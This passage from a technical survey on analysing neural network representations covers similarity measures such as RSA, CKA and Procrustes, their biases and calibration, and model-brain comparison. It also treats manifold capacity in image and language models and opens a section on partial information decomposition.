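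Noise correlations, like other correlations between single units, depend on the choice of axes. I_shuffle and I_diag also depend on it, but I doesn't change when the activations are rotated. For two units with equal slopes and c = 0.5, I is 1.33 and I_shuffle is 2, so the correlations seem to remove a third of the information. After a 45-degree rotation, the noise correlation is zero, and I and I_shuffle are both 1.33. A claim that noise correlations help or hurt therefore makes sense only for units with meaningful axes, such as MLP neurons.

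## Comparing representations across layers, models and brains

Most of the methods covered so far describe one population at a time. Researchers also want to know whether two populations, such as two layers, two models, or a model and a brain area, represent the same inputs in similar ways. They usually compare how each population arranges the inputs relative to one another. They can't subtract one activation matrix from the other, because the units don't correspond and the two populations usually have different numbers of them.

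### Distance tables and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, has three steps:

1. Give both systems the same inputs.
2. For each system, compute the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two tables of distances.

In a hypothetical example, four sentences differ in topic (a), grammatical number (b) and tense (c), each coded as +1 or −1. Systems X and Y each have two units, with activations 3a and b in X and 3a and c in Y.

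| Sentence | a | b | c | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cats slept | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2. The cat sleeps | 1 | −1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3. The trucks stop | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 4. The truck stopped | −1 | −1 | 1 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The six distances are:

| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
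| Y | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The ordinary correlation between the two rows is 0.99. Spearman's rank correlation, the traditional choice for RSA, is only 0.50, because it treats the step from 6.0 to 6.3 as equal to the step from 2.0 to 6.0. The choice of correlation therefore greatly changes how similar the two systems appear under RSA.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products between inputs instead of distances. With each column centred, linear CKA is

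CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, a, b and c are mutually uncorrelated, so the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 36, from the topic units. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore 1,296/1,312 = 81/82, or 0.99.

This population-level score misses a difference between the systems. A linear readout can recover grammatical number perfectly from X, but number is uncorrelated with both units of Y, so the best linear readout from Y is no better than guessing. With these four sentences, a nonlinear readout could still recover number from Y by combining topic and tense. Using all eight combinations of the three variables rules this out and leaves CKA at 81/82. A feature-level description would show the difference, because it would list topic and number for X and topic and tense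 for Y.

### What each measure ignores

CKA is high in the example because it weights features by the square of their variance. Topic has nine times the variance of the other feature, so it gets 81 times the weight. Other measures weight features differently.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one system's activations to match the other's as closely as possible. The stochastic shape metrics in the previous section extend this distance to noisy networks. If both activation matrices are first scaled to the same overall size, the match after rotation can be expressed as a cosine, which weights features by their variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each system, along which the activations correlate most strongly. Averaging these correlations gives every direction the same weight.

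| Measure | Changes it ignores | Weight of topic to the other feature | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | 81 : 1 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotation, overall scale | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| Average canonical correlation | Any invertible linear transformation | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |

RSA with Euclidean distances also ignores rotation and overall scale, and the rank version ignores any change that keeps the distances in the same order. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025), an extra centring step makes RSA equivalent to CKA.

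CCA, which weights directions evenly, fails when the layer is wide. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent directions as inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,000 texts, some linear transformation turns almost any activation matrix into any other, so such a measure scores almost all representations as identical. They proposed CKA for this reason. It matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, which the CCA measures of the time could not. They also found that wider networks learned more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but different late ones.

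None of these scores is a distance in the mathematical sense. Suppose one system encodes only a, another only c, and a third encodes both equally. The first two have a CKA of 0 with each other, and the third has a CKA of 0.71 with each of them. If we define distance as 1 − CKA, the first two systems are 1 apart, but the route through the third has length 0.59. This breaks the triangle inequality, which many clustering methods rely on.

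*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) fixes this by defining distance as the difference that remains after the best alignment from a permitted group, such as all rotations or all reorderings of the units. In the example above, the angles under the rotation version are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, so the two routes have equal length. With true distances, researchers can treat whole networks as points and apply standard statistics to them. Williams and colleagues did this with a database of 432,000 image networks. They also used the visual responses of mouse brain regions to predict each region's place in the anatomical hierarchy.

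### Tests against known differences

A similarity measure should be sensitive only to changes that affect what a network can do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance, and tracked how well a linear classifier could still classify a sentence's sentiment. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%. They called the damage detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

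| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The weights in the four-sentence example would predict this order. But projection-weighted CCA, the most sensitive measure, was also the most affected by irrelevant differences. It put layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Procrustes was the best compromise, and it also did consistently well in a larger benchmark of 30,480 comparisons. In one part of that benchmark, on accuracy with unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

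*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures more broadly, on 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tasks test whether a measure tracks differences in models' accuracy or individual predictions. Three others test whether it can group models by how they were trained, for example on true or random labels, and the last tests whether it scores nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

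CKA ranked first for language, but in a set of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, it had a rank correlation of 0.48 with differences in predictions and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Small choices in preprocessing also mattered. Two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they rescale the activations scored 0.49 and 0.86 at grouping BERT models by the share of random labels in their training data. All the tests used the last hidden layer of classifiers, so the rankings may not apply to the middle layers of a large language model.

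Later work hasn't found a single measure that is best overall. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reuses the ReSi models to compare whole networks, and reports that how well a similarity measure performs depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead judges measures by whether they group together models that share an architecture and training method, and group together brain responses from the same region in different people. It also notes that measures often give conflicting results. A researcher should therefore choose a measure by the kind of difference that matters to the question, and ideally test it on a pair of models known to differ in that way.

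### How simple features dominate the scores

Trained networks show the same imbalance as the four-sentence example. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs. The network had to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly and used each for one output. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

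One cause is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For instance, it can build XOR from "either input but not both" or from "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each method leaves different intermediate signals in the activations. When the researchers counted every signal that depended on the four hard inputs, and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

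*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), shows how this affects RSA. A network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks resembled networks trained on easy tasks more than they resembled one another. So RSA did not rank the networks by how much of their computation they shared.

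Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that only two directions in their network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs. A measure that ignored variance would therefore mostly compare directions that have no effect on behaviour. They also warn that interventions are only a partial remedy, because researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on.

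It isn't clear how large the effect is in language models. One reason for concern is that CKA gives the most weight to the ten directions that could be removed from Pythia-1B without harming its answers to science questions.

### Bias from too few inputs or too few neurons

With too few inputs, unrelated systems look similar. If two unrelated layers each have d independent units of equal variance, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d), which is 0.80 for 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs. When the variance is uneven, the participation ratio replaces d, so two unrelated layers with a ratio of 50 would score only about 0.05 over the same inputs. The bias still makes comparisons between models unfair, because wider models often have higher participation ratios.

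Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling. They randomly reorder the inputs of one system, recompute the score, and repeat this many times, typically taking the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold. The calibrated score is

(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

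Their method also corrects for a second source of inflation. Many papers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 chances of a high score. To correct for this, the researcher shuffles the data repeatedly, applying the same shuffle to all layers each time. For each shuffle, the researcher finds the best match again, then uses these best matches to set the threshold.

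Shuffling removes only agreement that arises by chance. Suppose two language models both have massive activations on the first token of each text, with the sizes given earlier for LLaMA2-7B, and are otherwise unrelated. If one row in 1,000 is a first token, their CKA is above 0.999. Shuffling nearly always pairs one model's extreme row with an ordinary row from the other, so the threshold is close to zero and the calibrated score stays near 1. The researcher has to remove such rows first and shuffle whole documents instead of single tokens.

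Recording too few neurons lowers the score instead. Kang and colleagues show that the main directions of variance in a small sample of cells differ from those of the full population, which reduces both CKA and CCA. They model each recorded cell as a random mixture of the population's activity. Under this assumption, the CKA between a population with participation ratio R and a sample of N of its own cells is about √(N/(N + R)), although the true similarity is 1. For R = 50, the score is 0.82 with 100 cells and 0.53 with 20. A brain area with fewer recorded cells will therefore score lower against every model, and a difference between two areas can come entirely from the number of cells recorded in each.

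Their correction assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law and estimates its steepness from the sample. It then calculates how far each direction is likely to have moved and finds the population similarity that best explains the measured one. It recovered much of the missing similarity in recordings from primate visual cortex. However, it can recover only the leading directions, because sampling noise hides those with small eigenvalues. Comparisons between two artificial networks don't need this correction.

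### Do models converge on one representation?

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is that capable models are becoming alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. Part of their evidence is that as language models and image models get larger, they grow more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even though one kind receives text and the other pictures.

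Their main measure was mutual nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, it finds the ten closest captions in the language model and the ten closest images in the image model, then calculates the share that the two sets have in common. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. This measure ignores the sizes of distances but can still miss a secondary feature. In the four-sentence example, both systems place each sentence nearest to the other sentence on the same topic, so the score with one neighbour is 1.

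Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of language and image models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to small distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

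Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that the neighbours in these tests aren't very close. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, and in such a small collection the nearest image to a car may show any other vehicle. They kept the same queries but searched larger collections, using the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger collection, the image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

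Pairs of language models or pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so this decline isn't inevitable. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% at every collection size, the agreement between text and images stayed stable. Similarly, with a million items, better language models agreed more with image models when the nearest 1% were counted, but not when the nearest ten were. In the original test with 1,024 items, recent language models also fell below this trend when ability was measured by reasoning benchmarks, though the trend partly continued for benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

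Koepke and colleagues then compared the models on ImageNet photographs with long captions. CKA between text and image models reached 83–92% of its value between different image models, but RSA with rank correlation reached only 51–58%. This gap resembles the one between 0.99 and 0.50 in the four-sentence example and apparently has the same cause. Three directions carried 80% of CKA's weight. RSA was 0.75 with only those three and fell to 0.55 as the others were added. Image models agreed with one another on the smaller directions, so these weren't noise. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap.

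In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied to the claim that only local neighbourhoods converge. They noted that earlier studies had compared a local measure of which inputs are near each other with global measures of distance, so the measures differed both in scale and in whether they compared distances. They added a global measure that does not compare distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two systems' trees have in common. After calibration, it rose with model capacity, as the neighbour score did. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, both scores fell and the trend flattened.

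Both halves of this result are weaker than they look. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so the "global" score largely measures local structure. The test of distances is so strict that two networks could be converging steadily and still fail it. At the middle setting, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 37%, and at the strictest setting, to almost zero. Applying the same settings to pairs of image models would show how much agreement is realistic.

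Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the original one. Text and image models agree on broad categories, and this agreement has grown as language models have become more capable, at least until recently. There is little evidence that they organise the details within a category in the same way. Models trained on the same kind of data agree on much of the detail, but this could be due to their similar training data as much as to the structure of reality.

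*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that scores based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. If a state is active for dogs and sometimes, by mistake, for foxes, the correlations alone don't determine whether it represents dogs or "dogs or foxes". Two models that make the same mistakes would have a high similarity score under either interpretation.

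### Standards for comparing models with brains

A correlation of 0.6 between a model and a brain area means little unless we know how well one brain matches another. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the match between brains as the standard for models. The researcher computes the distances between all pairs of animals and the distances from the model to each animal, correcting both for measurement noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. To pass fully, the model's behaviour must also be indistinguishable from the animals'.

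By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals in a common dataset from monkey visual cortex, and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, models remain far below the consistency between animals. The statistical part of the test is weak with few animals, however. Three animals give three distances between animals and three to the model, and a two-sided rank test comparing these two sets can't produce a p-value below 0.1. Every model would then pass that part at the usual 5% level. Reporting the size of the difference with a confidence interval would be more informative.

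The choice of mapping is just as important. Many studies, including those that relate intrinsic dimension to brain prediction, use linear regression to predict brain responses from a model's activations. This tests only whether the model contains what the brain area contains. A model that encoded everything in the area plus a thousand unrelated features would get a perfect score. Predicting the model's activations from the brain responses would expose the extra features, because those predictions would fail.

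Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that models should be compared to brains in both directions, using the same mappings that relate one brain to another. They look for the most restrictive set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Requiring a model to match cell by cell would be unfair if animals match each other only up to a linear transformation, while a looser mapping than animals need would give the model too much freedom.

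The first test used a simulated population of image networks that differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data. Linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's only moderately well, because the activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, distorted the relationship between them. Before that function, the two networks were close to linearly related in every layer. A mapping that undid the function, applied a linear transformation and reapplied the function predicted almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million images.

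The same mapping was also the best at telling layers apart. Thobani and colleagues measured this by checking whether a layer was closer to the same layer in other networks than to different layers. RSA did worse. So did matching units one by one, because it missed real similarities within a layer, and the seven-layer network, because it was flexible enough to make different layers look alike. A mapping can therefore predict more accurately and still distinguish mechanisms. Thobani and colleagues report similar results in mouse and human recordings, although there the mapping has to approximate the neurons' activation function, which isn't known exactly.

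The experiments of Lampinen and colleagues suggest a limit to any standard based on agreement between individuals. Two brains may compute the same feature in incompatible ways, so that neither predicts the other's version. A model that lacks the feature could then match each brain as well as the brains match each other. In the experiments, networks trained on easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched one another, even though the easy-task networks could not solve the hard tasks. The behavioural half of the NeuroAI Turing Test would detect this failure only if the researcher tested the right behaviour.

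### What a score supports

A high CKA is evidence that two systems arrange the tested inputs similarly along their highest-variance directions, but not that they have the same features or compute the same function. Researchers can check whether the similarity extends beyond those directions by removing them from both systems and recomputing CKA. In the four-sentence example, removing one direction from each system lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0. If a particular feature matters, researchers should test directly whether a linear readout can recover it from each system.

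A low score is harder to interpret because it can come from a small sample of neurons, noisy recordings, a few extreme rows in one system, or a measure that gives too much weight to small directions. Even when none of these applies, a low score shows only that the dominant directions differ. It does not prove that two systems solve a task differently, since the networks trained on the same hard tasks gave identical answers despite their low similarity to one another.

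Relative statements are safer than absolute ones. "Layer 10 is closer to this brain area than layer 20" is a reasonable conclusion if both layers have the same width, the inputs and neurons are the same, and the ranking holds under both CKA and Procrustes. The paper should also report the shuffled baseline and a ceiling, such as the score between two training runs or two animals. Units usually still correspond between checkpoints from the same training run, so researchers can compare activations unit by unit and see which units changed, which no rotation-invariant score can show.

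## Measuring how well a population separates categories

Manifold capacity measures how well a single population separates categories, whereas similarity scores compare two populations without reference to any task. Each category's cloud of activation vectors is called a class manifold. Capacity is the largest number of these manifolds per unit that a linear readout can split into two groups when each manifold is assigned to either group at random with equal probability. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed the theory for simple shapes such as balls in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) and extended it to clouds of any shape in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017).

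### From single points to balls

Suppose every class is a single point. The readout multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the point to a group by the sign of the sum. If the P points have no special alignment, the number of groupings that N units can produce is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two units and four points, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible groupings. The share is exactly half whenever P = 2N, and in a large layer it changes abruptly around that value. A readout from 1,000 units can produce about 99% of the groupings of 1,900 points, half of those of 2,000 points, and 1.5% of those of 2,100. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 per unit.

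Real classes are clouds, and the readout has to put every point of a cloud on the same side. Chung and colleagues first modelled the clouds as balls with dimension D and radius R, measured relative to the distance of the ball's centre from the origin. If the balls are extremely large, the readout has to ignore all D directions along which each class varies. Each class then uses up D of the layer's dimensions, and capacity falls to 1/(D + ½). For more moderate balls in many dimensions,

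capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

With D = 20 and R = 0.8, the capacity is 2.56/20 = 0.128 classes per unit, so 1,000 units could split about 128 such classes, compared with 2,000 single points.

The formula requires a large D and an R√D well above 1. At R = 1 the exact capacity is 2/(D + 1), so the approximation is 5% too high for 20 dimensions and 20% too high for five. It fails for small balls, where D = 20 and R = 0.1 give a capacity of about 5, above the limit of 2. Separating small balls is equivalent to separating points with a margin of R√D, which gives the correct capacity of about 1 for this example.

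For other shapes, the theory uses anchor points. These are the representative points, one per class, that determine the best boundary in each random grouping, much as a few examples determine a support vector machine's boundary. A class's radius and dimension describe how its anchor points spread out over many groupings. The dimension therefore depends on the class's size, which the participation ratio does not. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small, its effective dimension is about 14. As it grows, the short axes also start to make the readout harder, and the dimension approaches 200.

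### Estimating capacity from activations

The most direct way to estimate capacity is through repeated trials. A researcher projects the activations onto n random directions, draws random groupings of the P classes, and checks what share of those groupings a linear readout can produce. The critical dimension is the value of n at which this share reaches half, and capacity is P divided by that value.

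A faster method computes the critical dimension from the theory. The researcher flips the sign of every vector in one of the two groups, so that a successful readout gives a positive sum for all the vectors. All combinations of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone. The researcher draws a random vector with normally distributed entries, finds the nearest point in the cone, and squares that point's distance from the origin. The average over many random vectors and groupings is the critical dimension. If each class is one point and the points are perpendicular, the nearest point keeps the positive coordinates of the random vector and drops the negative ones, so the average is P/2, which again gives a capacity of 2.

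Capacity depends on the number of examples per class. P classes of M unrelated points each have a critical dimension of MP/2, so capacity can't fall below 2/M. This floor is 0.04 for 50 examples and 0.002 for 1,000, so capacities are comparable only if M is the same. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) also derives baselines for radius and dimension, which are about 1.46 and 0.73M for unrelated points. An estimated dimension of 37 from 50 examples per class is therefore what examples with no class structure would give. The usual check is to reassign the examples to classes at random and repeat the analysis, which keeps M and the overall distribution of activations but removes the class structure.

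The basic theory also assumes that the class centres lie in unrelated directions. In real layers, the centres often share a direction, for example because every activation vector includes the same constant offset. A large offset moves every centre away from the origin, which makes the radius look small. Cohen and colleagues therefore find and remove these shared directions before computing radius and dimension. Clustered centres lower capacity on average, though they make some groupings easier to separate. If animals lie close together and so do vehicles, splitting animals from vehicles is easy, but splitting cats and trucks from dogs and buses is hard.

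In their image networks, the estimate levelled off at about 50 classes, and radius and dimension hardly changed once the sample had several hundred units. Choosing units at random worked about as well as projecting onto random directions, except when activity was very sparse. SAE latents are very sparse, so a study of them should use random directions. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tests the geometric estimates on two artificial clouds of 200 points in 1,000 dimensions. When one property of the clouds changed and the others stayed fixed, the matching estimate changed with it.

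### Image and language networks in 2020

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to networks trained to classify photographs, using 50 classes at a time and 4,096 randomly chosen units per layer. In AlexNet, for the 10% of images that best represented each class, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The values for the raw pixels were close to those for unrelated points. For whole classes of roughly 1,000 images, capacity rose from the level of unrelated points to about ten times that, mostly in the last layers. It barely rose in an untrained network and stayed flat with shuffled labels.

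According to the ball formula, these changes in radius and dimension would raise capacity about sevenfold, from 0.019 to 0.128. The fall in dimension alone would multiply capacity by 4, and the fall in radius alone by 1.7. The researchers' own test also showed that dimension mattered more. When they used the measured dimension but fixed the radius at its pixel value, the balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last layer.

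Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, did the same for BERT and similar language models. Their classes included 80 common words, 33 parts of speech and 61 types of meaning, with 50 examples of each. BERT learns by predicting hidden, or masked, words. At masked positions, capacity for all three kinds of class rose with depth, as in the image networks. At unmasked positions it fell, most steeply for words, because the input already identifies the word and later layers mix in information from the context. A fall in capacity therefore doesn't mean that a layer is faulty, and researchers studying a language model have to specify which token they recorded.

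### Different ways of learning the same task

Networks can reach the same capacity with different geometry. For example, classes with R = 1 and D = 20 have a capacity of about 0.1, as do classes with R = 0.5 and D = 50. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used capacity and geometry to study how networks learn. In "lazy" learning, a network keeps its initial features almost unchanged and mainly adjusts its readout, while in "rich" learning it develops features for the task. A scale factor in training controls which happens. In an image network and in small two-layer networks, capacity rose more during richer training. The researchers also proved for a simplified two-layer network that capacity after one training step increases with the learning rate, which sets how much the features change in that step.

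They then trained recurrent networks with 300 units on tasks from neuroscience, such as judging noisy visual motion. The networks differed in the rank of their initial weight matrix, meaning the number of independent directions it acts on. All of them finished with about the same capacity, but those with low-rank initial weights started with a lower capacity and finished with classes that had a larger radius and a smaller dimension.

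The team trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear readout for the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100. As learning became richer, accuracy on the original classes kept improving, but accuracy on the new ones rose and then dropped sharply. The geometric explanation for the drop depended on the architecture. The new classes' radius grew in VGG-11, while their dimension grew in ResNet-18. Either change can account for a fall in capacity, so this analysis describes the failure more than it predicts it.

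Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, attempted a prediction. They measured only the training classes, in networks with nearly identical accuracy on those classes, and tested which measurements forecast performance on new ones. They used a newer version of the formula:

capacity = utility × (1 + 1/R²) / D

Utility is a factor between 0 and 1. Networks whose training classes had a lower dimension and lower utility did worse on new classes. Capacity stays the same if both halve, so someone measuring only capacity could miss this warning sign. A plausible reason for the link with lower dimension is that a network can make its training classes compact, and so easier to separate, by discarding distinctions needed to separate other classes.

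The researchers then compared two public sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but where the older set had higher dimension and utility, it did better on new datasets. This result is useful for choosing between models without knowing what any feature means. But the two sets came from different training recipes, which could have changed both the geometry and the transfer performance without one causing the other.

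### Prompts and steps of reasoning

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studied how a prompt changes the separation of categories in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to classify sentences by emotion, with 100 test sentences for each of five emotions. Some prompts contained an instruction, some contained up to 40 solved examples, and others were trained "soft prompts", which are input vectors that need not correspond to any words.

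Solved examples, even with wrong labels, raised capacity in the early and middle layers, measured on the average activation over the test sentence. Instructions had little effect there and mainly affected capacity at the last token of the prompt. Soft prompts had most of their effect in the later layers. Examples of a different task, such as classifying the topic, also raised the capacity for separating emotions in the middle layers, but lowered it at the last token in the final layers. The model therefore seems to extract several properties of a sentence first and then emphasise the one relevant to its answer.

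The most informative result is that, with five solved examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, while capacity at the last token hardly changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the emotions were still well separated but that the model's output layer did not make good use of the separation. Part of the problem may be the answer format. They counted any word outside the five labels as wrong, and accuracy below 10% is worse than guessing among the five, so the model may often have produced something other than a label.

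Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked capacity as a model wrote out its reasoning. The model, Ministral 3 8B, evaluated nested logical expressions with 31 steps, where the answer to each step was true or false. It got 99% of the final answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it answered immediately. For each step, the researchers divided the expressions into two classes by that step's correct answer and measured the classes' capacity.

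Capacity for a step peaked just before the model wrote that step's answer, fell quickly, and peaked again at a lower level when a later step used the answer. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, could still recover the answer long after capacity fell. The same pattern appeared when the model checked applicants against eligibility rules written in prose. Chun, Polo and Chung suggest that the model separates only what it currently needs, which leaves room for the next step. Some of the first peak is expected, though, because the model has to predict "true" or "false" as its next word at that point.

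### What capacity adds to a probe's accuracy

In the reasoning study, probes were equally accurate despite a difference in geometry. Values from AlexNet help explain how this can happen. By the ball formula, separating 50 classes under a typical random grouping takes about 390 dimensions if the classes have dimension 20 and radius 0.8, and about 2,650 if they have dimension 80 and radius 1.4. A readout with 4,096 units could separate the recorded examples perfectly in both cases. But if a later component read only 1,000 random directions, only the classes in the layer with the smaller dimension and radius would stay separable.

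A probe also tests only one grouping at a time, and its accuracy depends on choices such as the strength of regularisation. Capacity avoids fitting a probe, and its breakdown into radius, dimension and correlations suggests why one layer separates classes better than another. However, a researcher could also detect spare room by training probes on progressively fewer random directions until they begin to fail, which is close to the numerical procedure for measuring capacity. A probe would also have been enough to show that the prompted model failed to use information in its activations.

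Measuring capacity also requires choices, including how to group the classes. Cohen and colleagues used random groupings of all the classes, Kirsanov and colleagues separated one class from the rest, and Chun, Polo and Chung used a single true-or-false division. Capacity values from the three studies are therefore not comparable.

### Labels, linear readouts and use

Capacity requires labels, so it can't reveal a category that nobody has labelled. Wrong labels can badly distort it, because the standard method requires perfect separation of the recorded examples, and one mislabelled text can stretch a class's cloud deep into another. Labels also impose categories where there may be none. In BERT, capacity for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree fell across layers, even at masked positions. Mamou and colleagues note that depth is a number, so a measure based on classification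 may not suit it. The same caution applies to quantities that a model represents along a curve.

Capacity also assumes a linear readout, so low capacity doesn't show that the information is absent. If one class forms a ring around another, no straight boundary can separate them, but a small nonlinear network easily could. Random groupings give useful divisions no more weight than ones that no later layer would need, such as cats and trucks against dogs and buses.

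High capacity doesn't show that the network uses the separation, as the failed prompts demonstrate. To test whether it does, a researcher could remove the directions that separate two classes and check whether the model starts to confuse them. Removing other directions with the same variance would serve as a control.

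## Measuring synergy and redundancy between components

Manifold capacity describes what a readout can extract from a whole layer, but not how the layer's parts divide the information. Two attention heads might both carry the same fact, each carry half of it, or reveal it only in combination. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed partial information decomposition (PID) to measure these cases separately. PID splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant information, which is available from either source alone; the unique information in each source, which the other lacks; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together, as with XOR.

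### Three equations for four unknowns

For sources X and Y and a target T, the parts have to satisfy

I(X;T) = redundant + unique to X
I(Y;T) = redundant + unique to Y
I(X,Y;T) = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic

A researcher can estimate the three mutual informations on the left, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves only a difference:

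synergistic − redundant = I(X,Y;T) − I(X;T) − I(Y;T)

Raising the redundancy by 0.3 bits raises the synergy by 0.3 bits and lowers each unique part by 0.3 bits. The researcher has to choose a definition of redundancy to calculate these values.

The simplest choice is the minimum-mutual-information (MMI) rule, which sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X;T) and I(Y;T). *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) showed that several other definitions reduce to this rule when the variables are jointly normal and the target is a single number. MMI gives the largest redundancy that doesn't make a unique part negative, so it also gives the largest synergy.

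MMI is known to give redundancy even when the sources have nothing in common. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let the target be the pair (X, Y). Each source provides 1 bit about the target, and together they provide 2. MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information, and 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy. Yet X reveals only the first half of the target and Y only the second, so they share no information, and learning either half doesn't require combining them. Williams and Beer's definition, I_min, compares the sources separately for each outcome of the target, but it gives the same answer here. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) treats this as an error and proposes a measure that gives zero redundancy.

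| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each bit | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI or I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
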